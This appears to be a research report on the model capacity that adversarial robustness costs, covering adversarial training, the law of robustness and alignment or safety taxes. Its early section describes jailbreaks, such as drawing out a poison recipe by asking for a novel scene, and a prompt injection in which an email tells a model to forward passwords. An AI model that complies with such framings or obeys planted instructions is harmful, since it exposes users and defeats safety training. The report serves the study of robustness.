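# How much model capacity adversarial robustness costs, and what that means for safety taxes

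## What are adversarial robustness and a safety tax?

An adversarially robust machine-learning model keeps its correct or intended behaviour on every input an attacker may choose, not only on typical inputs. Most models aren't robust unless their developers work to make them so, and that work requires a larger model or longer training, lowers accuracy, or makes the model refuse more harmless requests. AI safety researchers call such a burden a safety tax, meaning whatever more developers must spend or give up for a safe system than for an equally useful unsafe one. If the safety tax for robustness rises as models grow, competing developers may decide not to make their models robust.

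### Two attacks

The best-known attack on an image classifier comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy took a photograph of a panda that Google's classifier GoogLeNet labelled correctly and changed each input value by at most 0.007, about the smallest difference that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. People cannot see the change, but GoogLeNet labelled the altered photograph "gibbon", according to the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017).

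Goodfellow and colleagues argue that such a small change can have a large effect because neural networks behave almost linearly. To a first approximation, they multiply each input number by a weight and add up the results. If an attacker shifts each of d inputs by an amount ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum shifts by ε × m × d, where m is the average magnitude of the weights. For example, if ε is 0.007, m is 0.01 and there are 150,000 inputs, roughly the count for a small colour photograph, the sum shifts by 10.5, although no single input has changed visibly.

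Attackers use text to manipulate language models. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to give help it was trained to refuse. For example, a chatbot that refuses to explain how to make a poison might write out the full recipe when the user asks for a scene from a novel in which a chemist teaches it to an apprentice. In a prompt injection, the attacker is usually a third party who puts instructions in something the model reads for its user, such as an email with a hidden line telling the model to forward the user's passwords.

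Such attacks can succeed often. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 250 prompts from a jailbreak collection on s1.1-7B, a language model with about seven billion parameters that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Before any further safety training, the model responded safely to only 48.8% of them.

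### Attack sets and accuracy

Robustness is defined relative to an attack set, the collection of changes the attacker may make to an input. For images, researchers usually let the attacker alter every pixel by up to a fixed amount, called the attack radius. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, the usual radius is 8 on the 0-to-255 scale of pixel brightness. Nobody has an equally tidy attack set for language, because a jailbreak may be any text, and two prompts that share almost no words can be requests for the same thing.

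Clean accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly without an attack. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under the strongest allowed attack. The two can differ widely. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a network in the ordinary way on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Its accuracy was 99.2% on clean inputs and 6.4% under a simple one-step attack.

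An evaluator can run only the attacks that exist, so measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on true robust accuracy. A second MNIST network, which Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist attack, scored 95.6% against the one-step attack, 93.2% against a 40-step attack and 89.3% against a 100-step attack with 20 random restarts. On RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust classifiers, the second-place entry scored 75.28% on the standard suite of attacks, and a different attack lowered that to 73.10%.

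Papers on language models more often report the attack success rate, which may be the share of attempts that succeed or the share of attacked examples on which the model fails. If an attacker rewords one forbidden request ten times and only one wording works, the rate is 10% counted by attempts and 100% counted by examples.

### Parameters and smoothness

A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. In this report, p is the number of parameters, n is the number of training examples, and d is the dimension of each input, which for an image is the number of pixel values. A model's capacity is how wide a range of functions it can represent. Researchers usually measure capacity by p, but this is a rough measure because two designs with the same p may differ in what they can represent.

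The theorems on robustness mostly concern smoothness. A function's Lipschitz constant is the most its output can change per unit of change in its input. If a score rises from 0.2 to 0.8 while the input moves a distance of 0.1, the constant is at least 0.6 / 0.1 = 6.

A small Lipschitz constant helps protect a classifier against small input changes by limiting how fast its score can change. If the constant is 6 and the label flips when the score drops below 0.5, then no change shorter than (0.8 − 0.5) / 6 = 0.05 can flip the label of an input that scores 0.8. But a robust classifier doesn't need a small constant, because it may be steep only in regions where no real input lies. Proving that smoothness requires more model capacity therefore doesn't by itself prove that robustness does.

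### Adversarial training

The standard way to make a model robust is adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the training inputs and trains the model on the results. Mądry and colleagues gave it the form that most later work uses:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

Here θ stands for the p parameters, x for an input, y for its correct label, S for the attack set, δ for the attacker's change and L for the loss, which is large when the model is wrong. The inner maximum is the loss from the most harmful change the attacker is allowed to make. The outer minimum is the lowest that the developer can make this worst-case loss, averaged over the data, by choosing the parameters. If it is close to zero, almost no allowed attack succeeds, including attacks nobody has thought of yet.

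Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so developers approximate it with projected gradient descent. Each step calculates how the loss responds to each pixel, shifts every pixel by a small fixed amount in the direction that raises the loss, and moves the image back into the attack set if it has left. To test this approximation, Mądry and colleagues restarted the procedure 100,000 times from random points around each of several test images. The final losses barely varied, which suggests that the attack comes close to the true maximum, although the test cannot rule out rare points with much higher loss that the search never reaches.

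A version that uses less compute takes a single large step. With it, Goodfellow and colleagues cut a network's error on attacked digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. But Mądry and colleagues found that at large attack radii, networks trained on one-step attacks had no resistance to multi-step attacks. The extra steps are hard to avoid, and they are why the method takes so much compute.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, counted the expense in forward passes, one forward pass being the computation that turns an input into an answer. An ordinary training step costs about three: one forward pass, plus a backward pass worth two that works out how to adjust the parameters. Their adversarial step costs about 27:

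- Ten attack steps cost two each, because each needs a forward pass and a cheaper backward pass that adjusts only the image.
- One more pass gives the model's answer on the unattacked image, for the attack to work against.
- The parameter update costs six, twice the ordinary three, since their loss compares the model's answers on the clean and the attacked image.

Adversarial training by this recipe thus takes nine times as much compute per step as ordinary training. Other recipes take less. By the same count, a seven-step attack followed by an ordinary update comes to 17 forward passes, a little under six times the normal amount. Once training ends, a robust network uses the same compute per answer as any other network of its size and design.

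### The safety tax

The computer scientist Paul Christiano popularized the word "tax" in a 2019 talk at EA Global, an effective altruism conference. He described a tension between making an AI robustly try to do what its user wants and making it competent. He defined the tax as "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment", as quoted in Wiktionary's entry for *alignment tax*. He credited the idea to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Many authors still use "alignment tax" instead of "safety tax".

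Christiano's notion of an alignment tax was narrower than the current one. According to a newsletter summary under his post *AI alignment landscape*, the tax applied to alignment, meaning what a system is trying to do, and not to competence. By that standard, a classifier that mistakes a panda for a gibbon is incompetent, and the cost of fixing it is not an alignment tax. The cost of fixing a chatbot that abandons its safety rules when a user asks for a novel fits the definition better. The summary also says that adversarial training may be necessary to make alignment reliable, in which case its cost would be part of the alignment tax.

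*Alignment Tax*, a reference page on the online forum LessWrong, describes two extremes. With no tax, nobody has a reason to deploy an unsafe system, while with a maximal tax, making a system safe destroys all of its usefulness, so the only choices are an unsafe system or none. For taxes in between, the page gives Christiano's two responses, which are to find the will to accept the tax or to do research that lowers it.

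Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, divided the tax into three kinds in the post *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. A performance tax is the ability a model loses through alignment. A development tax is the labour, computing and human feedback that alignment requires. A time-to-deployment tax is the delay before release. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model built from GPT-3 and trained with human feedback to follow instructions, Leike guessed that the development tax was 5 to 20% of GPT-3's development cost. The delay for GPT-3 was about nine months, and OpenAI later shortened a comparable process to three.

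Leike also proposed measuring lost performance in a common unit, the extra computing at answer time needed to make up for it. If the safer model must write two answers and keep the better one to match the unsafe model, it needs twice the computing, which is a tax of 100%. (By this count, Leike's other example, four answers on a tenth of all tasks, is a tax of 30%, although the post gives 40%.) A tax can also be negative. On average, people clearly preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. However, that result concerns helpfulness to ordinary users and involved no attackers.

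### The currencies of the cost

Robustness can cost a developer or its customers in at least five currencies.

| Currency | What one counts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | How much larger the robust model must be | Mądry and colleagues used a CIFAR-10 network with layers ten times wider than the original |
| Training compute | Operations to train the model | Nine times as many per step, by the count of Bartoldson and colleagues |
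| Answer-time compute | Operations for each answer | Two answers in place of one, a 100% tax |
| Lost ability | Accuracy on ordinary tasks | A fall from 57.8% to 18.5% on reasoning tests after one kind of safety training, in the study by Xie and colleagues |
| Wrongly refused requests | Share of harmless requests that the system turns down | An image generator that blocks legitimate pictures |

Some of these can be converted into one another. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a developer could halve the size of a robust CIFAR-10 classifier and keep its performance by using about 10% more training compute. But there is no known formula for converting others, such as a lower bound on parameters into a share of wrongly refused requests. A measured loss may also reflect a poor method more than any general law. When Xie and colleagues had the model reword the same safety examples in its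 own style before training on them, its reasoning score was 48.7%, compared with 18.5% without the rewording, and its average safety score was 96.3%, compared with 99.5%.

### From capacity to underpayment

The worry about robustness and competition rests on a chain of four claims:

1. A robust model needs more capacity than an ordinary one.
2. The extra need grows as models and their tasks grow.
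3. The developer bears the cost of robustness, while others share the benefit.
4. Developers therefore spend too little on it.

The claim that robustness needs capacity has both mathematical and empirical support. Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke proved that fitting n noisy data points smoothly in d dimensions takes on the order of n × d parameters, while an ordinary fit can manage with about n. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small networks against a strong attack, the networks gave the same answer to every image, although ordinary training made the same networks accurate. Their explanation is that a straight line separating two groups of points may still cut through the small boxes of possible attacks around those points, and a boundary that avoids every box has to bend more.

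Whether the need grows with scale is mainly an empirical question, and "grows" can refer to the total cost or to the multiple. A ninefold training cost is more money for a larger model, but a developer who could afford that multiple before may well afford it again. A rising multiple would be more serious. Some costs even shrink as a share of the total. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike judged most of the development tax to be independent of model size. Amanda Askell and colleagues went further in 2021, in a passage that Wiktionary quotes, and wrote that larger models "do not incur significant alignment taxes". They were referring to the ability a model loses in alignment training, not to extra parameters.

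Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) observe in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* that developers who do not bear the full risk of a failure may move money from safety to performance to be first, and they model such a race. Leike thought that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, because customers can switch suppliers easily. But developers sometimes benefit from safety themselves. Few people would buy an unsafe self-driving car, as Jensen and colleagues note, so manufacturers have their own reasons to pay for safety.

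The claim that developers underpay for robustness follows from the other three claims only with some added economic theory. It also needs a benchmark, which is what a developer would spend on robustness if it bore all the expected harm itself. A developer underpays if it spends less than that. Low spending alone is poor evidence of underpayment, since a developer with a cheap and effective defence would also spend little.

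## How many parameters does a smooth fit to noisy data need?

*A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (Bubeck and Sellke, 2021) proves that, for a broad class of models and data, a smooth fit to n noisy d-dimensional examples needs about n × d parameters instead of about n. This theorem is the main mathematical reason to expect a robust model to be larger than an ordinary one. It applies only to models that have memorised some of the noise in their training labels. Image classifiers often do this, but large language models probably don't for most of their training data.

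### The theorem

Suppose a developer has n training examples, each with an input x of d numbers and a label y between −1 and 1. The label is partly random, because the input doesn't fully determine it or the labellers made mistakes. The noise level, σ², is the variance of the label given the input, averaged over inputs. For example, if each correct label is 1 or −1 and the labellers get a tenth of them wrong at random, the noise level is 4 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.36. If a coin toss decides whether each label is 1 or −1, the noise level is 1.

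A model that has learned the true pattern and nothing else has a mean squared error of about σ² on its training examples. It can go lower only by matching some of the random part of the labels, which means memorising accidents of the training data. Let ε be the margin by which the training error falls below σ². Bubeck and Sellke proved that, with high probability over the draw of the data, every model with margin ε satisfies

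$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)\;\gtrsim\;\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

where Lip(f) is the model's Lipschitz constant and ≳ means "at least, up to constants and logarithmic factors". The result covers every setting of the p parameters at once, so it makes no difference how the developer found the setting.

Take a million examples with 1,000 values each, and set the constants and ε/σ to 1. Then n × d is a billion, and the bound falls as the model grows:

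| Parameters | Parameters per example | Lower bound on the Lipschitz constant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 | about 32 |
| 100 million | 100 | about 3 |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | 1 |

In Bubeck and Sellke's setting, inputs have a length of about 1. To lower a score from 1 to 0, the threshold at which the label flips, an attacker has to change the input by about its whole length if the Lipschitz constant is 1. If the constant is 32, a change of about 3% of the input's length may be enough.

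The theorem has three assumptions. The noise level must be above zero, since otherwise a small class of models might happen to contain one that is both smooth and perfectly accurate. The parameters must not be astronomically large, and a small change in them must change the model's outputs only slightly. Finally, the inputs must satisfy isoperimetry, which means that any smooth function of the input is nearly constant. Formally, for every bounded function f with Lipschitz constant L and every t,

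$$\Pr\big(|f(x)-\mathbb{E}f|\ge t\big)\;\le\;2\exp\!\left(-\frac{d\,t^2}{2cL^2}\right)$$

where c is a constant that depends on the data. Points spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere have this property, as do points from a suitably scaled normal distribution. If d is 1,000 and c is 1, a function with L = 1 strays from its average by 1 or more with a probability of at most 2e⁻⁵⁰⁰. For L = 10 the limit is about 1.3%, and for L = 32 the inequality allows any probability at all. In high dimensions, then, a function must be steep if its value is to differ much from one typical input to another.

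The figures in the table are order-of-magnitude estimates. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (Peter, 2026) derives explicit constants but does not optimize them. Its version of the bound multiplies p by a logarithm and divides the whole expression by 512. If the margin is 0.5 and the logarithm is 18, the lower bound on the million-parameter model's Lipschitz constant is about 0.007 instead of 32. A simple distance calculation gives a higher bound than 0.007. Two random inputs of length 1 typically lie about 1.4 apart, so a model that outputs 1 for one and −1 for the other has a constant of at least 2 / 1.4, or about 1.4. The law is therefore useful for estimating how the number of parameters needed grows with n and d, but not for computing the minimum size of a particular model.

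### Why a small model can't do it

The proof starts with a single smooth function, chosen independently of the data. Suppose the labels are coin tosses. To fit them, the function must output 1 on about half of the inputs and −1 on the rest. But by isoperimetry its outputs cluster around one average, which can't be close to both 1 and −1. So the function outputs at least one of these values with probability at most about exp(−d/L²) on each input. The n inputs are independent, and about half of them have the less likely value as their label, so the probability that the function fits them all is at most about exp(−nd/L²).

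Now suppose the developer can choose among N such functions after seeing the data. The probability that at least one fits is at most the sum of their separate probabilities (the union bound), which is N times the tiny probability for a single function. This sum stays tiny unless log N is at least about nd/L², so a fit is likely only if L is at least about the square root of nd / log N.

A model with p real parameters can compute infinitely many functions, so Bubeck and Sellke approximate them with a finite grid of parameter settings. The grid is fine enough that every possible setting is close to a grid point with almost the same outputs. If the grid has K values for each parameter, it contains N = Kᵖ models, so log N is p × log K. Substituting this into the union bound gives the square root of nd/p, up to a logarithmic factor. Real computers already restrict parameters to a grid, since a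 parameter stored in 16 bits has at most 65,536 possible values, which makes log K at most about 11.

The proof needs one more step when a model fits only partly below the noise level. Bubeck and Sellke show that if a model has margin ε, the average product of its outputs and the noise in the labels is almost certainly at least ε/4. For a fixed smooth function, a correlation this large is about as unlikely as in the coin-toss case, except that the exponent gains a factor of ε². The rest of the argument is the same.

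### A smooth fit with about n × d parameters

Large models can fit noisy data smoothly. Bubeck and Sellke place a smooth bump on each training input. The bump has the height of that input's label and fades to zero at a distance of 1. Random points on a high-dimensional sphere are almost always more than 1 apart, so no bump affects the value at any other training input. The sum of the bumps fits every label exactly, and its Lipschitz constant stays bounded as n and d grow, provided n is at most polynomial in d. Writing the function down takes n × (d + 1) numbers, because each training input has d coordinates and a label.

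Smaller models can reach the other points on the trade-off. In the example with a million inputs of 1,000 values, one could project the inputs onto 100 dimensions. This leaves only 100 million numbers to store, but it shrinks the distances between inputs by a factor of about √10, or 3.2, so the bumps must be 3.2 times as steep. That matches the middle row of the table. The bound is therefore tight for data of this kind, up to logarithmic factors.

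A neural network can do the same job as the sum of bumps, which is a lookup table. *A Law of Robustness for Two-Layer Neural Networks with Arbitrary Weights* (Shmalo, 2026) constructs a two-layer network with 2n hidden units that fits any n labels on well-separated inputs with a Lipschitz constant below 5. The network has roughly 2 × n × d parameters.

Neither construction would be useful as a classifier. A new random input almost always lies more than 1 away from every training input, so the sum of bumps gives it a score of zero. The law concerns how smoothly a model can memorise its training data, and a model that does this perfectly can still be useless on new inputs.

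### MNIST and ImageNet

Bubeck and Sellke compared their law with an experiment by Mądry and colleagues, who trained networks of several sizes on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, to resist attack. In Bubeck and Sellke's reading of the results, the smaller networks had a robust accuracy of about 10%, the same as giving one answer for every digit. Robust accuracy jumped to about 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at around 3 million.

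MNIST has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels each, so n × d is 47 million, far more than either figure. But most ways of filling in 784 pixels look like static, and real digits vary in far fewer independent ways. Bubeck and Sellke hope that the law still holds if d stands for this smaller number, the effective dimension, and they can prove it for data on certain curved surfaces. With an effective dimension between 15 and 150, the law requires about 1 million to 10 million parameters for MNIST, compared with 60,000 under the old rule of one parameter per example.

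Bubeck and Sellke rightly call the comparison "highly speculative". The law relates training error to the Lipschitz constant, while Mądry and colleagues measured accuracy on attacked test images. The law also measures an attacker's change by its overall length, but the attackers in the experiment could change every pixel by a fixed amount. Nobody knows the noise level of MNIST either. Bubeck and Sellke take it to be the error rate of a reasonably good ordinary model, a couple of percent. By that standard, a network with 90% robust accuracy may not be below the noise level, so the fact that one needed only 200,000 parameters doesn't count against the law. The experiment does show that robust accuracy needed several times more parameters than there were images, as the law would suggest.

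ImageNet has about 14 million photographs with roughly 200,000 values each. Bubeck and Sellke assume that its effective dimension is roughly a hundred times smaller than the literal one. If it is 2,000, then n × d is 28 billion, and they give a range of 10 billion to 100 billion parameters. The networks that researchers had trained robustly on ImageNet by 2021 had 100 million to 1 billion, so robust ImageNet models may not have existed yet only because nobody had trained a large enough network.

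This estimate depends almost entirely on the effective dimension. Bubeck and Sellke cite a study that puts ImageNet's at about 40. Multiplied by 14 million images, that gives 560 million parameters, which is within the range researchers were already using. They choose a larger number because, for the purposes of isoperimetry, data on a small sphere of radius r behave as if their dimension were d/r². With a radius of 0.1 instead of 1, a dimension of 40 becomes 4,000, and the estimate rises by a factor of 100, to 56 billion. But nobody has measured that radius for ImageNet.

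### Distillation, early stopping and enormous weights

In distillation, a developer trains a large network and then trains a small one to imitate it. The small network needs less compute for each answer, but it cannot be as smooth as the large one if it fits the data below the noise level. The theorem covers every setting of the small network's parameters, including whichever one distillation finds.

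Bubeck and Sellke's law also covers a small network whose parameters were chosen using a large one. If a developer keeps only s of the large network's p parameters and sets the others to zero, the union bound has to include every possible choice of which s to keep. This replaces p in the law with s and adds log p to the logarithm that multiplies it. Even for a network with a trillion parameters, log p is only about 28, so the original network would have to be exponentially large to make a real difference.

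A developer can avoid the law by stopping training early, when the error reaches the noise level and before the model begins to memorise. According to Bubeck and Sellke, experiments by Leslie Rice, Eric Wong and Zico Kolter on adversarially trained networks confirm that this helps. If the true pattern in the data is smooth and simple, a small model may be able to learn it and be robust, as long as it doesn't also learn the noise. The law shows that smooth memorisation takes many parameters, but a developer who wants a robust classifier doesn't need it to memorise the data.

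Enormous weights create another loophole, so Bubeck and Sellke's theorem has to limit their size. A single real number has infinitely many digits, so one parameter could in principle encode many functions, and the parameter count would then be uninformative. Bubeck and Sellke used this principle to construct a three-layer network that can match at least three quarters of a set of random labels by adjusting one number, with a Lipschitz constant that doesn't grow with n.

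In two-layer networks, the loophole seems to be closed. Bubeck, Yuanzhi Li and Dheeraj Nagaraj conjectured that any two-layer network with m hidden units that fits n noisy labels has a Lipschitz constant of at least about the square root of n/m, whatever the size of its weights. Such a network has about m × d parameters, so this is the same law. In July 2026, Shmalo proved the conjecture up to a logarithmic factor for ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, and for all other units whose response consists of straight pieces.

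Shmalo's proof uses the fact that a two-layer ReLU network computes a function made of flat pieces that meet at creases, with at most one crease per hidden unit. Creases in different places can't cancel. If the function has Lipschitz constant L, its slope can change by at most 2L at a crease, since the slope on each side is at most L. However large the original weights are, one can therefore rewrite the network with coefficients bounded in terms of L, and the counting argument works again. For smooth activations, the question is still open for most widths. The loophole matters little in practice, because parameters stored in 16 bits can't have infinitely many digits.

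### Untidy data

The assumption of isoperimetry is harder to defend for real data than a limit on the size of the weights. Wu, Huang and Zhang (2023) dropped isoperimetry in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* and allowed any distribution of inputs within a bounded region. Their lower bound on the Lipschitz constant is about the square root of n/p, without the factor d. By this bound, n parameters might be enough for a smooth fit, so a developer with a million examples might need only a million parameters instead of a billion.

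The two results don't conflict. Wu and colleagues' bound has to hold for the easiest data as well as the hardest. Inputs of 1,000 values might all lie along a single curve, for example, and then 999 of the dimensions add no difficulty. Wu and colleagues argue that about n parameters may suffice in practice. They note that a model with a million parameters can robustly fit the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10, and that 10 million to 100 million parameters are enough for the 10 million images of ImageNet. But the CIFAR-10 figure comes to 20 parameters per image, which is also what the original law gives if the effective dimension is 20. This kind of evidence can't distinguish between the two laws as long as researchers are free to choose the effective dimension afterwards.

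Wu and colleagues also proved a bound that doesn't depend on model size. Any function that fits n examples in d dimensions below the noise level has a Lipschitz constant of at least about n^(1/d), because more points in the same region lie closer together, and some close neighbours have different labels. Ignoring constants, the bound reaches 2 at n = 2ᵈ. No dataset will ever be that large in 1,000 dimensions, but 1,024 examples are enough in 10. If the effective dimension of the data is very low, more parameters can't restore smoothness once the dataset is large.

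Peter relaxed the assumptions less and kept the factor d. One extension covers data from several sources, such as the classes in a collection of photographs. The original theorem requires a single value of c large enough for the worst source, but this extension can use the average. Another covers models with K outputs, for which the bound on the ordinary Lipschitz constant falls by at most a factor of √K.

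A third extension replaces isoperimetry with a weaker condition, under which large deviations are rare but not as rare as in a normal distribution. The law then holds in the same form only if p times the logarithm is at most 61n. With a logarithm of 18, that is about 3.4 parameters per example. The theorem therefore rules out a smooth fit for small models but doesn't apply to models with close to n × d parameters, and Peter proved that some limit of this kind is unavoidable. Bubeck and Sellke had already noted that their argument gives a bound of n√d / p under a similar condition. By that bound, a smooth fit to a million examples with 1,000 values each needs at least 32 million parameters, which is 32 times the number of examples but far less than n × d, or a billion.

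### From smoothness to robustness

A function with a large Lipschitz constant may still be flat almost everywhere. Bubeck and Sellke point out that its average squared slope can be exponentially small even when it fits noisy data. Showing that small models are easy to attack therefore requires a result about ordinary inputs.

von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, supply one for classifiers. They replace the Lipschitz constant with the average distance from an input to the nearest point where the classifier's answer changes. This also fixes another problem. A developer can halve the Lipschitz constant of a classifier's score by dividing the score by two, but this changes none of the answers and makes the classifier no harder to attack.

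The result holds under isoperimetry, with a finite set of possible classifiers, at least as many parameters as examples, and some mild regularity conditions. Suppose a classifier has p parameters and is trained on n examples in d dimensions. If its training error is lower by a fixed margin than the best error any classifier in the set can achieve on new data, then the average distance from an input to its decision boundary is at most about the square root of p/(nd). With 1,000 dimensions and one parameter per example, that is at most about 0.03, for inputs of length about 1. Keeping the distance constant as d grows again takes about n × d parameters. Because the bound applies to the average over real inputs, a small classifier that has memorised noise is weak on those inputs, not only in places where no input falls.

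Von Berg and colleagues also trained networks with four or eight hidden layers on MNIST and CIFAR-10 until they fit at least 99% of the training labels. They estimated each input's distance to the boundary by attacking it with increasingly large changes until the answer flipped. The distance grew with the width of the network and then levelled off. The growth is in the direction the law predicts, but the experiment doesn't test the n × d threshold. The fully connected networks also classified only about 50% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. The measured distances are upper estimates, because a stronger attack might have found a closer boundary.

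Having enough parameters doesn't guarantee robustness. In *Beyond the Universal Law of Robustness*, Bombari, Kiyani and Mondelli (2023) studied two simplified networks under ordinary training, without attacks. They measured sensitivity at a fresh test input, defined as the input's length times the model's slope at that input. If the sensitivity is 10, an attacker who changes the input by 10% of its length can shift the output by about 1.

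The first network is a random features model, in which the first layer keeps its random starting weights and the developer trains only the last one. Bombari and colleagues proved that its sensitivity grows at least as fast as the sixth root of n, however many parameters it has, so the lower bound doubles with 64 times as many examples. The proof requires inputs of high dimension compared with n, and an activation function whose average slope isn't zero. The second model, the neural tangent kernel, is a linear approximation to a two-layer network around its starting weights. If its activation function is even, giving the same output for t and −t, its sensitivity is at most about the square root of nd/p, up to a logarithm. It therefore becomes robust at roughly nd parameters, the fewest the law allows.

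The activation function also mattered in their experiments. On artificial data, the sensitivity of the second model kept falling as the model grew if the activation squared its input. With the common activation tanh, it levelled off at a value about ten times higher. A developer could therefore use n × d parameters and still get a fragile model. Bombari and colleagues didn't analyse adversarial training, which might do better with the same number of parameters.

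It is also unclear what the law implies for robust accuracy on new data, which is what developers care about. Bubeck and Sellke called this "a fantastic open problem", and *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) makes some progress on it. No model's expected error on new examples can be below the noise level. The paper shows that if a smooth model's training error is well below that level, its error under attack must be higher on new examples than on the training examples. When the attack is weak, it must be higher by nearly the full gap between the noise level and the training error. The paper uses this result to recover the n^(1/d) bound on the Lipschitz constant, and a finer analysis makes the bound also depend on the attack radius. But neither result involves the number of parameters, so there is still no theorem that converts a target for robust test accuracy into a model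 size.

### Does the law apply to language models?

A language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. This task has a high noise level because most sentences could continue in many ways. To get its training error below that level, a model would have to memorise which continuation each training text happened to use.

Memorising takes parameters even if the fit needn't be smooth. Peter, who credits the observation to Wu and colleagues, proved that a model with p parameters can't beat the noise level on n data points by a margin of ε unless p is at least of order n × ε², up to logarithmic factors. Language models usually have far more training tokens than parameters. For a model with 10 billion parameters and a trillion training tokens, n is 100 times p. Ignoring constants, its margin can be at most about 0.1, on a scale where the noise in coin-toss labels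 is 1. Counting bits also suggests a limit. At 16 bits per parameter, the model holds 160 billion bits, which isn't enough to record even one random bit for each of the trillion tokens.

The law's premise therefore seems mostly to fail for the initial training of language models, but this is an inference that nobody has proved. Peter's explicit constants are too weak to settle this, because they rule out memorisation only when there are at least about 18,000 examples per parameter (again with a logarithm of 18). The basic theorem also assumes independent examples, whereas tokens in the same document depend on one another. Peter extended the law to one kind of dependent data, in which each input depends on earlier ones only through the one just before it, but tokens in text can depend directly on much earlier ones. Moreover, a model may well memorise passages that occur many times in its training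 data.

Von Berg and colleagues take the opposite view, writing that current language models "still operate deep in the overparameterized interpolation regime", meaning that these models have the capacity to bring their training loss close to zero. They offer no measurement for this. Their theorem assumes at least as many parameters as examples, and the model in the example above has one parameter per hundred examples if each token counts as an example.

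If the inference is right, the law limits how much a robust language model can memorise rather than setting its minimum size. If d is 1,000, the developer wants a Lipschitz constant of about 1, and there are 100 tokens per parameter, the training error can be at most about 0.003 below the noise level. The law allows a model that stays within that margin to be smooth at its present size. The model would lose the ability to recite its training text, which matters little for most purposes.

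It isn't obvious what d or smoothness should mean for text. A jailbreak may share almost no words with the plain request it disguises, so a model whose output changes slowly under small edits could still comply with it. Von Berg and colleagues note that self-attention, the operation by which language models relate tokens to one another, generally has no finite Lipschitz constant. They see this as a reason to prefer their own measure, the distance to a decision boundary, but that measure also assumes a meaningful distance between inputs.

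Safety training differs because developers often do it with a small set of examples after the main training. A model with seven billion parameters could easily memorise 1,000 labelled requests, including the noise, which would satisfy the law's premise. But with 1,000 examples, n × d exceeds the number of parameters only if d is above seven million. Below that, the lower bound on the Lipschitz constant is less than 1, and the law does not rule out a smooth fit, although ordinary training may not find one.

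## How does the parameter cost grow with the strength of the attack?

Stronger attacks require larger networks, but nobody knows how much larger. For a network that only has to withstand attacks on its training examples, the best lower and upper bounds on the number of parameters agree when the attack is vanishingly small, but differ by a factor of thousands or more at realistic strengths. For some datasets, withstanding attacks on new inputs requires a number of parameters that grows exponentially with the dimension.

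### Robust memorisation

The law of robustness concerns a model's Lipschitz constant, which depends on its steepest point anywhere. Robust memorisation is the more direct requirement that a network give the correct label to every point within the attack radius of each training example. Outside these regions its output doesn't matter, so it can jump abruptly from one label to another.

Kim, Moon and Yun (2025), in *The Cost of Robustness*, measure attack strength by the robustness ratio, ρ, which is the attack radius divided by half the smallest distance between two training examples with different labels. If the most similar photographs of a cat and a dog are 2 apart, an attack radius of 0.1 gives a ratio of 0.1. At a ratio of 1, balls with the attack radius around the two photographs touch, and no continuous function can label both balls correctly. Above 1, the balls overlap, and points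 in the overlap would need both labels.

Only the ratio of the two distances matters. Storing pixel brightness on a scale from 0 to 1 instead of 0 to 255 shrinks both distances by the same factor, and rescaling the first layer's weights compensates for the change.

The ratio depends on the dataset as well as the attacker. Adding examples can only reduce the smallest distance between classes, so the same attack radius may give a higher ratio on a larger dataset. Two nearly identical photographs with different labels can push the ratio above 1, and then no network, however large, can robustly memorise the data.

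### Memorisation without robustness

At a ratio of zero, the network only has to label the training examples themselves. This takes surprisingly few parameters. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2021), in *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks*, proved that about √n are enough, or about 1,000 for a million examples, as long as no two examples lie too close together. Their network works as follows:

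1. The first layers project each input onto a line, so that every example becomes a single number.
2. The line is cut into about √n stretches with about √n examples each. For each stretch, one very long weight contains the positions of all its examples in its digits, and a second long weight contains their labels.
3. The remaining layers read out these digits a few at a time, compare each position with the input, and output the label of the one that matches.

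No ReLU network can do this with many fewer parameters, because the number of parameters limits the VC dimension, which is the largest number of points that a class of models can label in every possible way. ReLU networks with p parameters have a VC dimension of at most about p², so labelling a million points in every possible way takes at least about 1,000 parameters.

The network saves parameters by storing more bits in each weight. A thousand weights of about 1,000 bits each hold about a million bits, enough to record a million arbitrary yes-or-no labels. Vardi and colleagues proved that a network with this few parameters needs weights this long. With ordinary 16-bit weights, a network needs at least 62,500 weights just to record those labels.

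The network is also only 12 units wide and about 1,000 layers deep. If the developer limits the depth to 100 layers, the number of parameters rises to about 10,000. *Memorization capacity of deep ReLU neural networks characterized by width and depth* (Yang and Yang, 2026) shows that developers can trade width for depth, and that a network can memorise the data if its width times its depth is about √n.

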